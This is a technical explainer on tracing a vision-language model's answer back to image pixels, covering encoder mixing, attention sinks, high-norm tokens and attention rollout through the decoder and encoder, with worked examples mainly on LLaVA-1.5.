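# Tracing a vision-language model's answer back through its language decoder and vision encoder to the image

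## How an image passes through a vision encoder and a language decoder

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in an image and text and produces text in reply. Most open vision-language models join two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The first is the vision encoder, which turns the image into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers). A small module called the projector then converts these vectors into the form that the second transformer, the language decoder, accepts. The decoder takes in the converted vectors alongside the user's question and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

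An attribution map scores each part of the input by how much a particular answer depended on it. If a model answers "red" to a question about the colour of a car, a good map gives the car high scores. In a vision-language model, the map can score the vectors that enter the decoder (a token-level map) or the image itself (a pixel-level map). Making a pixel-level map requires tracing the answer back through both the decoder and the encoder, and the route depends on how the two are connected. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that researchers still use as a test case, connects them in about the simplest way.

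### One image in LLaVA-1.5

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA-1.5 largely from existing parts. Its vision encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and its decoder is Vicuna, an open language model. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that the version with seven billion decoder parameters has 24 layers in the encoder and 32 in the decoder.

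The encoder accepts only images of 336 by 336 pixels, and implementations differ in how they make a rectangular photograph square. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) pads the photograph, while *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) crops it. On the *LLaVa* documentation page for its widely used software version of the model, Hugging Face advises users to turn on padding if they want to match the original outputs. Anyone who lays a map over the photograph needs to know which method was used, because cropping removes part of the scene and padding adds patches that show nothing.

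The encoder cuts the square into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes one vector for each of the 576 patches. CLIP's encoder also has an extra vector, the class token, that doesn't correspond to any patch. It takes part in attention inside the encoder, but LLaVA-1.5 drops it before passing the patch vectors on. By default, Hugging Face's version takes the patch vectors from the second-to-last encoder layer. The last layer then has no influence on the answer, so a method that traces credit back into the encoder should start at the second-to-last layer.

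The projector then turns the vectors into 576 visual tokens, one for each patch. In LLaVA-1.5, it is a two-layer network with a simple nonlinear function (GELU) between the layers. The original LLaVA, introduced a few months earlier in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), used a single matrix multiplication. Both projectors apply the same weights to each vector separately, so no information moves between grid positions at this step.

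The decoder takes a sequence as input, so the model arranges the grid of patches in raster order, row by row from the top left to the bottom right. If rows and columns are counted from zero, the patch in row *r* and column *c* is at position 24*r* + *c*. The patch to its right is one position later, and the patch directly below it is 24 positions later. The last patch of one row and the first patch of the next are adjacent in the sequence but at opposite edges of the image.

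*LLaVA-Mini* (2025) describes a layout in which the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) comes before this block of image tokens and the user's words come after it. A tutorial in Towards Data Science prints the template: two sentences about a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant, the label "USER:", the image, the question, and the label "ASSISTANT:". This template puts roughly 35 text tokens before the first patch. The format that Hugging Face gives starts at "USER:", so only about five text tokens precede the image. Many formal descriptions omit the text before the image. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes the image tokens as simply prepended to the question. In practice the first position holds text, so an analysis script that assumes the image starts there will assign scores to the wrong patches.

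The decoder computes a probability for every possible next token at the last position of the prompt, the end of "ASSISTANT:". The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. A ten-token answer therefore has ten maps, and combining them into a single map for the whole answer requires a rule.

### Attention, the residual connection and position

Each transformer layer does two things. Self-attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position alone. For self-attention, the layer computes three vectors at every position: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. Position *i* takes in a weighted average of the values, with weights that depend on how well its query matches each key:

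$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query or key vector, and the softmax turns each position's scores into positive shares that sum to one. These shares form the attention matrix *A*, whose row *i* gives the share of information that position *i* draws from each position. A layer runs this operation several times in parallel with different weights, and each copy is a head with its own attention matrix.

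The mask term *M* is zero where attention is allowed and minus infinity where it is forbidden, which makes the forbidden attention shares exactly zero. The vision encoder has no mask, so every patch can attend to every other. The decoder has a causal mask, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) writes this rule as *A*[*i*, *j*] = 0 for *j* > *i* and notes that it holds in every decoder layer and head.

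Each layer adds its result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. This addition is the residual connection, and the running sum at each position is the residual stream. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) interprets the residual connection as slowing the mixing between tokens, since each round adds a token's earlier representation back and the token keeps its identity for longer. The attention matrix does not include this addition, so a position's attention weight on itself may be only a tenth even when most of its content passes through unchanged.

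Attention by itself is blind to order, apart from what the mask imposes, so both networks need a position signal. CLIP's encoder adds a learned vector for each grid position at the start. Vicuna uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its place in the sequence. The rotation acts on two coordinates at a time, and each pair turns at its own speed. Turning both vectors by the same angle leaves their match unchanged, so the score depends on the positions only through the distance between them:

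$$(R_i q)\cdot(R_j k) = q \cdot R_{j-i}\, k$$

Under RoPE, the match between a query and a key tends to weaken as the distance between them grows. If they are identical before rotation, with equal weight in all 64 coordinate pairs and the usual range of speeds (a base of 10,000), their match is 1 at distance 0. It falls to 0.97 at distance 1 (the right-hand neighbour in LLaVA-1.5), 0.59 at distance 24 (the patch directly below) and 0.23 at distance 576 (from the top-left patch to the first text token after the image). The pairs that rotate fastest fall out of alignment first. *Feather the Throttle* (Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy, 2024) calls this weakening RoPE's long-term decay. Trained queries and keys are not identical, and a head can learn to prefer some other distance, so these figures describe a tendency. The distances are measured along the raster sequence, which makes them a poor guide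 to distance in the picture.

### The attention pattern of a two-by-two image

The difference between the two stages is easiest to see on an image of four patches. Call the top row 1 and 2 and the bottom row 3 and 4, and let one text token, T, follow the image. Rows stand for the position that attends, columns for the position it attends to, and a dot marks permitted attention. In the encoder:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
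|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **2** | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **3** | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| **4** | ● | ● | ● | ● |

In the decoder:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | ● | | | | |
| **2** | ● | ● | | | |
| **3** | ● | ● | ● | | |
| **4** | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| **T** | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

All five positions in the decoder can attend to patch 1, but only two can attend to patch 4. This imbalance can bias a map toward early patches regardless of what they show. The mask also isolates the patches less than the second table suggests. Position 1 cannot attend to position 4 in the decoder, but visual token 1 may already contain information about patch 4 because information passed between the two patches in the encoder. This spread of one patch's content into the outputs at other grid positions is called encoder mixing.

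The empty cells in the T column mean that a question placed after the image cannot alter the visual tokens. The decoder's vectors at all 576 image positions are the same in every layer for any two questions about one photograph. All computation that depends on the question happens at the text positions. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that models store global information about the image in the question's tokens. Evidence from a patch can therefore reach the answer through the question, even if the answer does not attend to that patch directly.

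That holds only when the image comes first, which varies between models. Liu and colleagues randomly placed the image before or after the first question when training the original LLaVA. LLaVA's current template always puts the image first, as *Where the Image Sits* (2026) notes. *MedProb* (2026), a study of medical question answering, put the text before the image for Gemma 3, Google's open model family, following the official model cards. In that order, the visual tokens can attend to the question, so their vectors depend on it.

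### Three families of attribution method

Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, adjusting for the residual connection, to estimate how much of each input reaches the output. Gradient methods measure how much the answer's score would change if an input changed slightly. Relevance propagation starts with the answer's score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, from last to first, using rules meant to keep the total constant. Researchers developed all three methods on single networks. In a vision-language model, each method also has to trace the answer through the projector, which is easy in LLaVA-1.5 because each visual token corresponds to exactly one grid position.

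### Designs that change the route

InstructBLIP, also from 2023, has no such one-to-one link between patches and tokens. Its projector is a small transformer, the Q-Former, with a fixed set of learned query vectors. Each query gathers information from the whole encoder grid through attention, and the results become the visual tokens. Because this process resamples the image, the tokens don't correspond to fixed positions in it. Drawing a token-level map over the photograph therefore requires a further step, such as following the Q-Former's attention, to link the tokens back to patches. Liu and colleagues describe the Q-Former as instruction-aware, which means the question enters earlier than in LLaVA-1.5. Qwen-VL, the first vision model in Alibaba's Qwen line, also resampled the image, using a single cross-attention layer.

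From Qwen2-VL on, the Qwen models merge neighbouring patches instead, turning each block of two by two into one token. InternVL3.5 does the same, and reduces a 32 by 32 grid to 16 by 16. Gemma 3 goes further: according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it averages a 64 by 64 grid down to 16 by 16, so that sixteen patches share one token. Merged tokens keep their place in the picture but cover more of it:

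| Model | Image side (pixels) | Encoder grid | Visual tokens | Side of the square behind one token (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 | 24 × 24 | 576 | 14 |
| PaliGemma, smallest size | 224 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 14 |
| InternVL3.5, single view | 448 | 32 × 32 | 256 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 | 896 | 64 × 64 | 256 | 56 |

A token-level map of Gemma 3 cannot separate two objects inside the same 56-pixel square. Recovering finer detail requires tracing back through the pooling step into the encoder, where the square's sixteen patches are still distinct.

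Some decoders also relax the causal mask. In *PaliGemma*, Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) describe a Google model whose decoder allows full attention across the image and the prompt, and applies the causal mask only to the answer. They wanted to get the most out of a small model. Full attention lets information about the task reach the image tokens. In the two-by-two example, with T as part of the prompt, all ten empty cells of the decoder's table fill in. Gemma 3 relaxes the mask less than PaliGemma does. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3's image tokens attend to one another in both directions. With the image first and the text still under the causal mask, the six empty cells among the patches fill in and the four in the T column stay empty.

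In Gemma 3, five of every six decoder layers use local attention with a span of 1,024 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). When a long text follows the image, tokens near the end of the text can attend directly to the visual tokens only in the remaining layers.

Many models also split large images into tiles. LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, encodes up to five views of an image separately, so the encoder mixes information only within each view. In the configuration that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) tested, this produces at most 2,880 visual tokens. In the high-resolution variant of LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues added a smaller copy of the whole image to the tiles. Each spot in the scene therefore contributes to at least two visual tokens, and anyone mapping scores onto the image has to add the scores of those tokens.

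Recent open models mostly keep the three-part design. Gupta and colleagues describe an encoder, a projector and a causally masked decoder in both families they studied, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. Google's T5Gemma 2 instead passes the visual tokens and the text together through a second encoder with bidirectional attention, and every decoder layer uses that encoder's output. An attribution method therefore has to trace T5Gemma 2's answer back through three transformers to reach the pixels.

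## What a score on a visual token means and what a score on a pixel means

A token-level map and a pixel-level map of the same answer can peak in different places and both be correct, because they measure the effects of different changes. The score on a visual token is how much the model's support for its answer falls when a neutral vector replaces that token after the encoder has processed the intact photograph. The score on a patch of pixels measures the effect of changing the patch before the encoder runs. The encoder then recomputes every visual token's vector, and the change can affect any of them.

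In symbols, let *x* be the image patches, *E* the encoder together with the projector, *h* = *E*(*x*) the visual tokens, and *D*(*h*) the score that the decoder gives the answer. A bar marks the neutral replacement, which sits at position *i* in the token-level score *t* and at position *j* in the pixel-level score *p*:

$$t_i = D(h) - D(h_1,\dots,\bar h,\dots,h_n), \qquad p_j = D(E(x)) - D(E(x_1,\dots,\bar x,\dots,x_n))$$

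Most attribution methods estimate the scores from attention weights or gradients instead of making these deletions, which would take 576 extra runs for each map of LLaVA-1.5. The estimates should still match the scores that the deletions would give.

### A worked example with two patches

Take an image of two patches, each described by a single number: *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 2. The encoder mixes them into two tokens, and the decoder uses only the first:

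$$h_1 = 0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2 = 1.4, \qquad h_2 = 0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2 = 1.8, \qquad f = 3h_1 = 4.2$$

With zero as the neutral value, four deletions give both maps:

| Set to zero | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Answer's score *f* | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 | |
| Token 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Token 2 | 1.4 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Patch 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Patch 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

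Token 1 gets the entire score at the decoder's input, but patch 2 scores higher than patch 1 at the image because it supplied 0.8 of the 1.4 in token 1. Drawing the token-level scores over the image would highlight patch 1 and leave patch 2, the more important patch, blank.

The two maps have the same total, 4.2, because every step here is a weighted sum and the neutral value is zero. In such a network, we can also calculate the pixel scores without deleting anything. Using the chain rule, we multiply the weights between a patch and the answer, then multiply by the patch's value. This gives 3 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 for patch 1 and 3 × 0.4 × 2 = 2.4 for patch 2. Real networks contain nonlinear steps, so their deletion scores need not add up to any particular total.

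The order can reverse without heavy mixing. If token 1 takes a share *m* of its weight from patch 2 and the rest from patch 1, the pixel scores are 3(1 − *m*) for patch 1 and 6*m* for patch 2. Patch 2 scores higher than patch 1 once *m* passes one third, when most of the token's weight still comes from patch 1.

The choice of neutral value matters too. Suppose the average patch has the value 1, and a researcher deletes a patch by replacing it with the average. Patch 1 is already average, so replacing it changes nothing, while replacing patch 2 lowers the score by 1.2. Two average patches produce tokens of value 1, so the researcher deletes a token by setting it to 1. Replacing token 1 lowers the score by 1.2, and replacing token 2 changes nothing. The token map therefore gives all the credit to token 1, while the patch map gives it all to patch 2.

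### How far real encoders mix patches

The 23 encoder layers that LLaVA-1.5 uses can mix information between image patches almost without limit, although the residual connection works against this. How much mixing occurs has to be measured experimentally.

Neo and colleagues, in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), tested the effect of deleting visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5. They chose photographs from COCO, a standard collection with labelled objects, in which a small object appeared exactly once and the labels listed fewer than four objects. They covered the object with noise and kept the photograph only if the model could no longer identify the object, which ruled out scenes where the model could guess it from its surroundings. In the remaining 4,318 images, they deleted chosen visual tokens by replacing them, after the projector, with the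 average token from 50,000 other photographs.

The table gives the percentage of correct identifications that became wrong. The open questions asked things like what was on a bed, and covered a separate set of 100 hand-picked images. Integrated gradients, the attribution method used for comparison, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Tokens replaced (average number) | Describing the image | Yes/no question | Open question |
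|---|---|---|---|
| At the object's position (12.6) | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Object and tokens up to two away (60) | 77 | 64 | 92 |
| Highest by integrated gradients (40) | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Random (40) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These results are good evidence that information about an object stays roughly at the object's position in the image. About 33 tokens, under 6% of the grid, hold most of what the model needs, while 40 random tokens hold almost none of it. The image selection also allows a comparison with pixel-level deletion. Noise over the object's pixels made the model fail on every photograph that passed the filter, but removing the tokens at the same position made it fail on a third of them or fewer. Evidence from those pixels must therefore survive in tokens at other positions, and the jump in failures when the adjacent tokens are also removed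 suggests that much of it is in those tokens. We can't tell exactly how much from this experiment, because adjacent tokens also show the object's immediate surroundings, which may help the model guess, and because replacing pixels with noise is different from replacing tokens with an average token.

Later work also supports local storage. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, confined an object or a piece of text to a single patch and found that one visual token can carry the object's identity, colour and shape, or the written characters, before the decoder processes it. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, plotted which positions attend to a given patch near the end of CLIP's encoder. For ordinary patches, these were mostly close neighbours.

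Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, scored each visual token by the angle between its last-layer vector in the decoder and the decoder's output direction for a word in the query. Without any training, the high-scoring areas in LLaVA-1.5 matched the outlines of the described objects with an overlap of about 65% (shared area divided by combined area) on RefCOCO, a set of photographs with phrases that each identify one object. An overlap that high would be hard to explain if tokens mostly carried content from elsewhere in the image. The scores show where content related to a word is, but a token can match a word without affecting the answer.

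The logit lens, an older readout, gives less consistent results. It applies the decoder's output matrix to a token's vector in some layer and lists the resulting words. In 170 photographs with large objects, Neo and colleagues found that only 24% of the tokens on an object decoded to the object's name, even in the best layer for each image. In a small Qwen2-VL model, the figure was 6.5%.

Mixing also depends on the encoder. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, as the source of features for an image generator. DINOv2's patch vectors captured the detail of each patch and its relation to nearby regions, while CLIP's captured much less about the surroundings. Results from LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, may therefore understate the mixing in models with other encoders.

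### Background patches that hold global information

A small number of patch vectors lose much of their local content. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, identified them in DINOv2 by their unusually large norm, or length. In the largest version of the model, most vectors had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These outliers occurred at patches that closely resembled their neighbours, typically plain background, and emerged around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only in the three largest sizes of the model, and only after the first third of training.

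Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single vectors to find out what the outliers contained. The linear model predicted a patch's exact position 42% of the time from an ordinary vector and 23% of the time from an outlier. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but they were better for classifying the whole image. Accuracy at identifying the aircraft model in a photograph was 79% from one outlier vector and 17% from one ordinary vector. For car models, the figures were 85% and 11%. The gap was only 69% to 66% on ImageNet, a broader test of everyday categories. The researchers concluded that large encoders detect redundant patches and reuse their vectors to store information about the whole image.

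They found similar outliers in OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and CLIP's own encoder in LLaVA-1.5 has them too. Luo and colleagues typically counted three to five visual tokens per image with norms above 100, while most were below 60. The grid position of such a token doesn't show where in the image its evidence came from. If an answer depends on the token, a token-level attribution map correctly gives it a high score, but the score appears on, say, a patch of sky. Painting over the sky would probably change the answer little, because the encoder gathered the token's content from elsewhere in the image.

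When Neo and colleagues replaced the high-norm tokens, about three per image, the model lost between 0 and 5% of its correct identifications. It has become less clear what these tokens store, since *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that outliers in the DINO family relate more to texture and structure than to recognisable concepts.

To remove the outliers, Darcet and colleagues gave the encoder a few spare tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. Encoders trained with registers had no outliers among their patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the outliers to a small set of neurons and showed that adding registers to an already trained model works about as well as retraining it with them. In vision-language models, adding them this way improved the match between the generated text and the relevant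 image regions.

However, smoother maps are not necessarily more faithful. *Register and CLS tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that in a model with registers, the class token may draw its content mainly from them. If so, a smooth attention map over the patches leaves out most of what shaped the encoder's summary of the image.

### Visual attention sinks

A problem that looks similar to the encoder's high-norm patches arises in the decoder, and it affects any map made from attention weights. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) observed that a few visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 receive high attention no matter which word the model is processing, even when they show nothing relevant. They called these tokens visual attention sinks.

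Language models were already known to attend heavily to uninformative text tokens such as the start-of-text marker. Kang and colleagues found that two entries of the decoder's internal vector, numbers 1415 and 2533, take extreme values both at that marker and at the visual sinks, most of which lie in the background. Benchmark performance hardly changed when the researchers stopped text positions from attending to the sinks, but it dropped significantly when they blocked the same number of random visual tokens. A deletion test would therefore give sinks scores near zero, even though they are among the brightest points on an attention map.

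Luo and colleagues showed that some of the heavily attended tokens, or sinks, in LLaVA-1.5 originate in the vision encoder rather than the decoder. These are the encoder's high-norm patches, which also draw attention in the decoder but activate entries 982, 2494 and 3263. On average, an encoder-born sink received 1.13% of the attention from the answer's tokens and a decoder-born sink 1.27%, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary visual token. *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes sinks by these two origins.

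Researchers disagree about whether encoder-born sinks carry useful information. Luo and colleagues got strong results on questions about the whole scene when they gave the decoder only these few tokens, but leaving the tokens out helped on questions about local detail. Fan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite view of the same model. They found that the average encoder-born sink vector is almost identical across images, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, and that the decoder mostly ignores these tokens. Removing both kinds of sink barely changed the average benchmark score (52.8 against 52.7).

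The deletion results are compatible, because a token can be sufficient for answering a broad question and still be unnecessary if ordinary tokens carry the same information. The similarity figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors of length 100 can have a cosine of 0.99 and still each contain an image-specific part of length 10. The disagreement over attention is harder to resolve, though the different norm cut-offs (100 for Luo and colleagues, 75 for Fan and colleagues) may account for some of it.

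The origin of decoder-born sinks is clearer. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten recent models. It counted a visual token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and drew at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention within the image were spread evenly. Sinks took 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which has the same vision encoder but a different language model.

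In four of the seven models with strong sinks, a sink's key pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink. In the other three, the alignment was looser but still distinguished the sinks from other visual tokens. Any query that gives high attention to the text sink therefore tends to give high attention to these visual tokens too. Zhang and colleagues tested this by editing keys in the four closely aligned models. Removing the shared direction eliminated the attention the sinks received, and copying the text sink's key onto eight random visual tokens gave those tokens over 90% of the attention within the image.

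They then moved each sink's key back to the typical value for the image along that one direction, without changing its content. In those four models, the attention went back to the text sink. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, but the map changed far more. The most-attended visual token was never on the object in question before the edit, and was on it in 16 to 72% of images afterwards, depending on the model. Before the edit, sinks held 29 to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3 to 16% of the attention output because their value vectors are small.

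Gemma 4, Google's successor to Gemma 3, is an exception. Most of its decoder layers attend only within a limited span, and in these tests the text sink was too far back for the question's tokens to attend to it. In those layers, a few visual tokens act as sinks instead. They have value vectors of ordinary size, and editing their keys changed the model's output noticeably. Deleting every sink from a map would therefore remove tokens that Gemma 4's answers partly depend on.

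The choice of layer also matters. *SAGE* (2026), a study of visual grounding in decoders, found that attention in the early and final layers falls on almost the same image regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the prompt. Sinks may also be related to errors. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified a closely related group of background tokens that the logit lens decodes to the same meaningless word across layers. The heads that attend most to the image gave these tokens a larger share of that attention when the model named an object that wasn't there. This is a correlation, and it is consistent with the finding that the tokens themselves contribute little.

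### Enlarging a token-level map over the photograph

Most published heatmaps of vision-language models are built from token-level scores. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe a typical procedure, which puts each token's score back at its grid position, stretches the grid to the size of the image, sets negative scores to zero and blurs the result slightly. The blurring makes the map look as though it has a separate value for every pixel, but a map for LLaVA-1.5 is made from only 576 scores, one per visual token.

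The procedure rests on the assumption that encoder mixing is negligible. In a network of weighted sums with zero as the neutral value, if *S*ᵢⱼ is the share of token *i*'s content that came from patch *j*, the pixel scores are

$$p_j = \sum_i S_{ij}\, t_i$$

Enlarging the map is equivalent to setting *S*ᵢⱼ to one when *i* = *j* and to zero otherwise, which assigns all of token 1's score to patch 1. In the two-patch example, token 1's actual shares were 43% from patch 1 and 57% from patch 2.

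Local mixing causes less error when the evidence covers a large area. Suppose each token takes 80% of its content from its own patch and 5% from each of the four patches that share an edge with it. If a single token has all the credit, enlarging the map puts 20% of that credit in the wrong place. If the credit is spread evenly over a square block of tokens, most of the leakage stays inside the block. The misplaced share is then 20% divided by the number of tokens along one side, which is 5% for a four-by-four block and 2% for a ten-by-ten block. So an enlarged map can be a fair guide to which large object mattered but still be unreliable for its edges, or for anything only a patch or two wide, such as a distant road sign.

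The error is much larger for a token that stores global information. If the token draws equally on all 576 patches, each patch should get 0.17% of its credit, but the enlarged map gives all of it to one 14×14-pixel square.

Attention sinks also make the overlay misleading, because their scores are already wrong at the decoder's input. Zhang and colleagues used attention maps to choose a window of a photograph, a third of its width and height, for Qwen3-VL-8B to process in more detail. The window missed the object in 78% of cases with the raw map and in 10% with the sinks removed. Correcting the token-level scores was enough to make the map useful for choosing windows, which suggests that encoder mixing was mild at that scale.

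At the decoder's input, the assumption holds exactly if a model has no vision encoder and converts each patch separately. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) tested how much of an image can be reconstructed from its visual tokens. Short pieces of text were readable in 22 of 24 cases for Fuyu and 21 of 24 for Gemma 4, both of which the paper classes as encoder-free. The tokens of LLaVA-1.5, InternVL and Qwen3-VL revealed the text's location but never its wording. Further tests linked exact recovery to how densely the tokens sample the characters, so the difference between the two groups does not directly measure mixing.

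Some methods try to repair the overlay without going back through the encoder. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, argue that a token's content reflects a region wider than one grid cell, so tying its score to a single cell fragments the map. They transform the image in several ways to move the cell borders, then average the resulting maps. The average depends less on one particular grid, but every map in it still comes from vectors that the encoder has mixed.

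Comparing one map with another has a similar limit. Shukla and Kira (2026), in a separate paper also titled *SAGE*, compare a decoder attention map with a gradient-based map taken at the encoder's last layer, and treat overlap as a sign that the model's words are grounded in the image. Both maps score grid positions after the encoder has mixed information between them, so the maps can agree and still highlight the wrong pixels. A more direct check is to cover the highlighted area in the image, run the whole model again, and compare the fall in the answer's score with the fall from removing the tokens at the same positions.

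## Multiplying attention matrices through both stages

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout for text models. In a vision-language model, a rollout of the decoder gives each visual token a share of the credit for the answer, and a rollout of the encoder links each visual token to patches of the image. Multiplying the two gives a composed attribution from the answer to the image patches.

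### Rollout in one transformer

Abnar and Zuidema first average the attention matrices of a layer's heads into a single matrix *A*. The layer adds its attention output to the incoming vectors *V*, so they approximate the result as *V* + *AV*, or (*A* + *I*)*V*, where the identity matrix *I* represents the residual connection. Each row of *A* + *I* sums to two, so they halve it and then multiply the layers together, with the last layer on the left:

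$$\tilde A_\ell = \tfrac12 A_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \tilde A_L\,\tilde A_{L-1}\cdots\tilde A_1$$

The entry *R*ᵢⱼ is the share of output *i* that rollout assigns to input *j*. Matrix multiplication computes it by multiplying the shares at each step of a route between the two, then adding these products over all routes.

In an example with two patches and two identical layers, position 1 attends to the patches with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and position 2 with weights 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging this attention matrix with the identity gives the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). Content from patch 2 can move to position 1 in the lower layer, which contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or in the upper layer, which contributes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Rollout adds these contributions, giving patch 2 a share of 0.34 in output 1.

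The original evidence for the method comes from small text models. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural, then blanked out each word in turn to measure how much the prediction depended on it. The rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment model, the correlations with gradients were only 0.09 and 0.13. None of these models had a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout becomes biased toward early tokens in a masked decoder.

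### Joining the decoder to the encoder

The two rollouts cannot simply form one long product, because the decoder's sequence contains text and the encoder's contains only image positions. The usual way around this is to take the decoder's row for the position that produces the answer token, keep the entries for the visual tokens, and divide them by their sum. Call the resulting row of shares *d*. The composed map is then

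$$c = d\,P\,E$$

where *P* links visual tokens to the encoder's output positions and *E* is the encoder's rollout matrix. (In the previous section, *E* stood for the encoder itself.) Every row of *P* and *E* sums to one, so *c* does too. This is the weighted sum that converts token scores into pixel scores in a linear network, with attention weights standing in for the true shares.

In LLaVA-1.5, *P* is the identity matrix because each visual token comes from one grid position. If a projector merges two-by-two blocks of patches, each row of *P* can have an entry of 1/4 for each of the four patches. Equal weights are a natural choice for a projector that averages its inputs, but they are only a guess for Qwen's projector, a trained network that may weight the patches unequally. For a resampler such as the Q-Former, *P* has to come from the projector's own attention.

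For LLaVA-1.5, the encoder part, *E*, covers 23 layers, and its matrices have 577 rows because they include the class token. Removing that token only after the multiplication keeps the routes that connect patches through it. The remaining rows then need rescaling to sum to one.

Dropping the decoder's text entries before multiplying its layers together can lose image evidence that reaches the answer through text tokens. Zhang (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that visual information about the relevant objects moves to the question's tokens in the middle layers and reaches the last position in the higher ones. Suppose, ignoring the residual connection, that in the last layer the answer's position draws 20% from patch 1 and 80% from a question token, which in the layer below drew half its content from patch 2 and half from its own input. If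 we drop the text from the last layer's row, patch 1 gets all the weight. If we multiply the layers first, patch 1 gets 20%, patch 2 gets 40% and the question token's own input gets 40%. Dropping the text after that and rescaling gives *d* = (0.33, 0.67), which ranks patch 2 above patch 1.

Words that the model has already generated can carry image evidence in the same way. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an officer's cap supports the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the patch showing the cap 164th of 176. Following the single strongest route through the generated text raised it to 51st, and adding up all the routes raised it to 2nd.

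Rescaling *d* also hides how much the answer depended on the image. Naqvi (2025), in *Visualising VLM attention*, plotted the share of decoder attention on the image while a model described a cat. The share ranged from about 10% to 33% over 27 generated tokens. After rescaling, the map for the 10% token is as bright overall as the one for the 33% token. Publishing the image's total share alongside each map would fix this.

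Many scripts also set attention to the first token, a common attention sink, to zero. This is harmless in a causal decoder if the first token comes before the image, because it then cannot contain image information. It is riskier in models with full attention over the prompt, where the first token can attend to the image. Ruiz (2025), in *Drilling Down into Multimodal Attention*, suggests that PaliGemma 2 uses its start-of-text token as a "broker" for visual information.

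### How encoder mixing changes the map

A four-patch example shows what *E* does to a map. Suppose that each encoder output keeps a share 1 − *s* of its own patch and takes the remaining share *s* from a pattern *u* common to all positions. If **1** is a column of ones and *P* is the identity, then

$$E = (1-s)I + s\,\mathbf{1}u^{T}, \qquad c = dE = (1-s)\,d + s\,u^{T}$$

The second equation follows because the entries of *d* sum to one. Let the decoder give patch 2 most of the credit, with *d* = (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), and let *s* = 0.6:

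| Common pattern *u* | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing (*s* = 0) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Even over all patches | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
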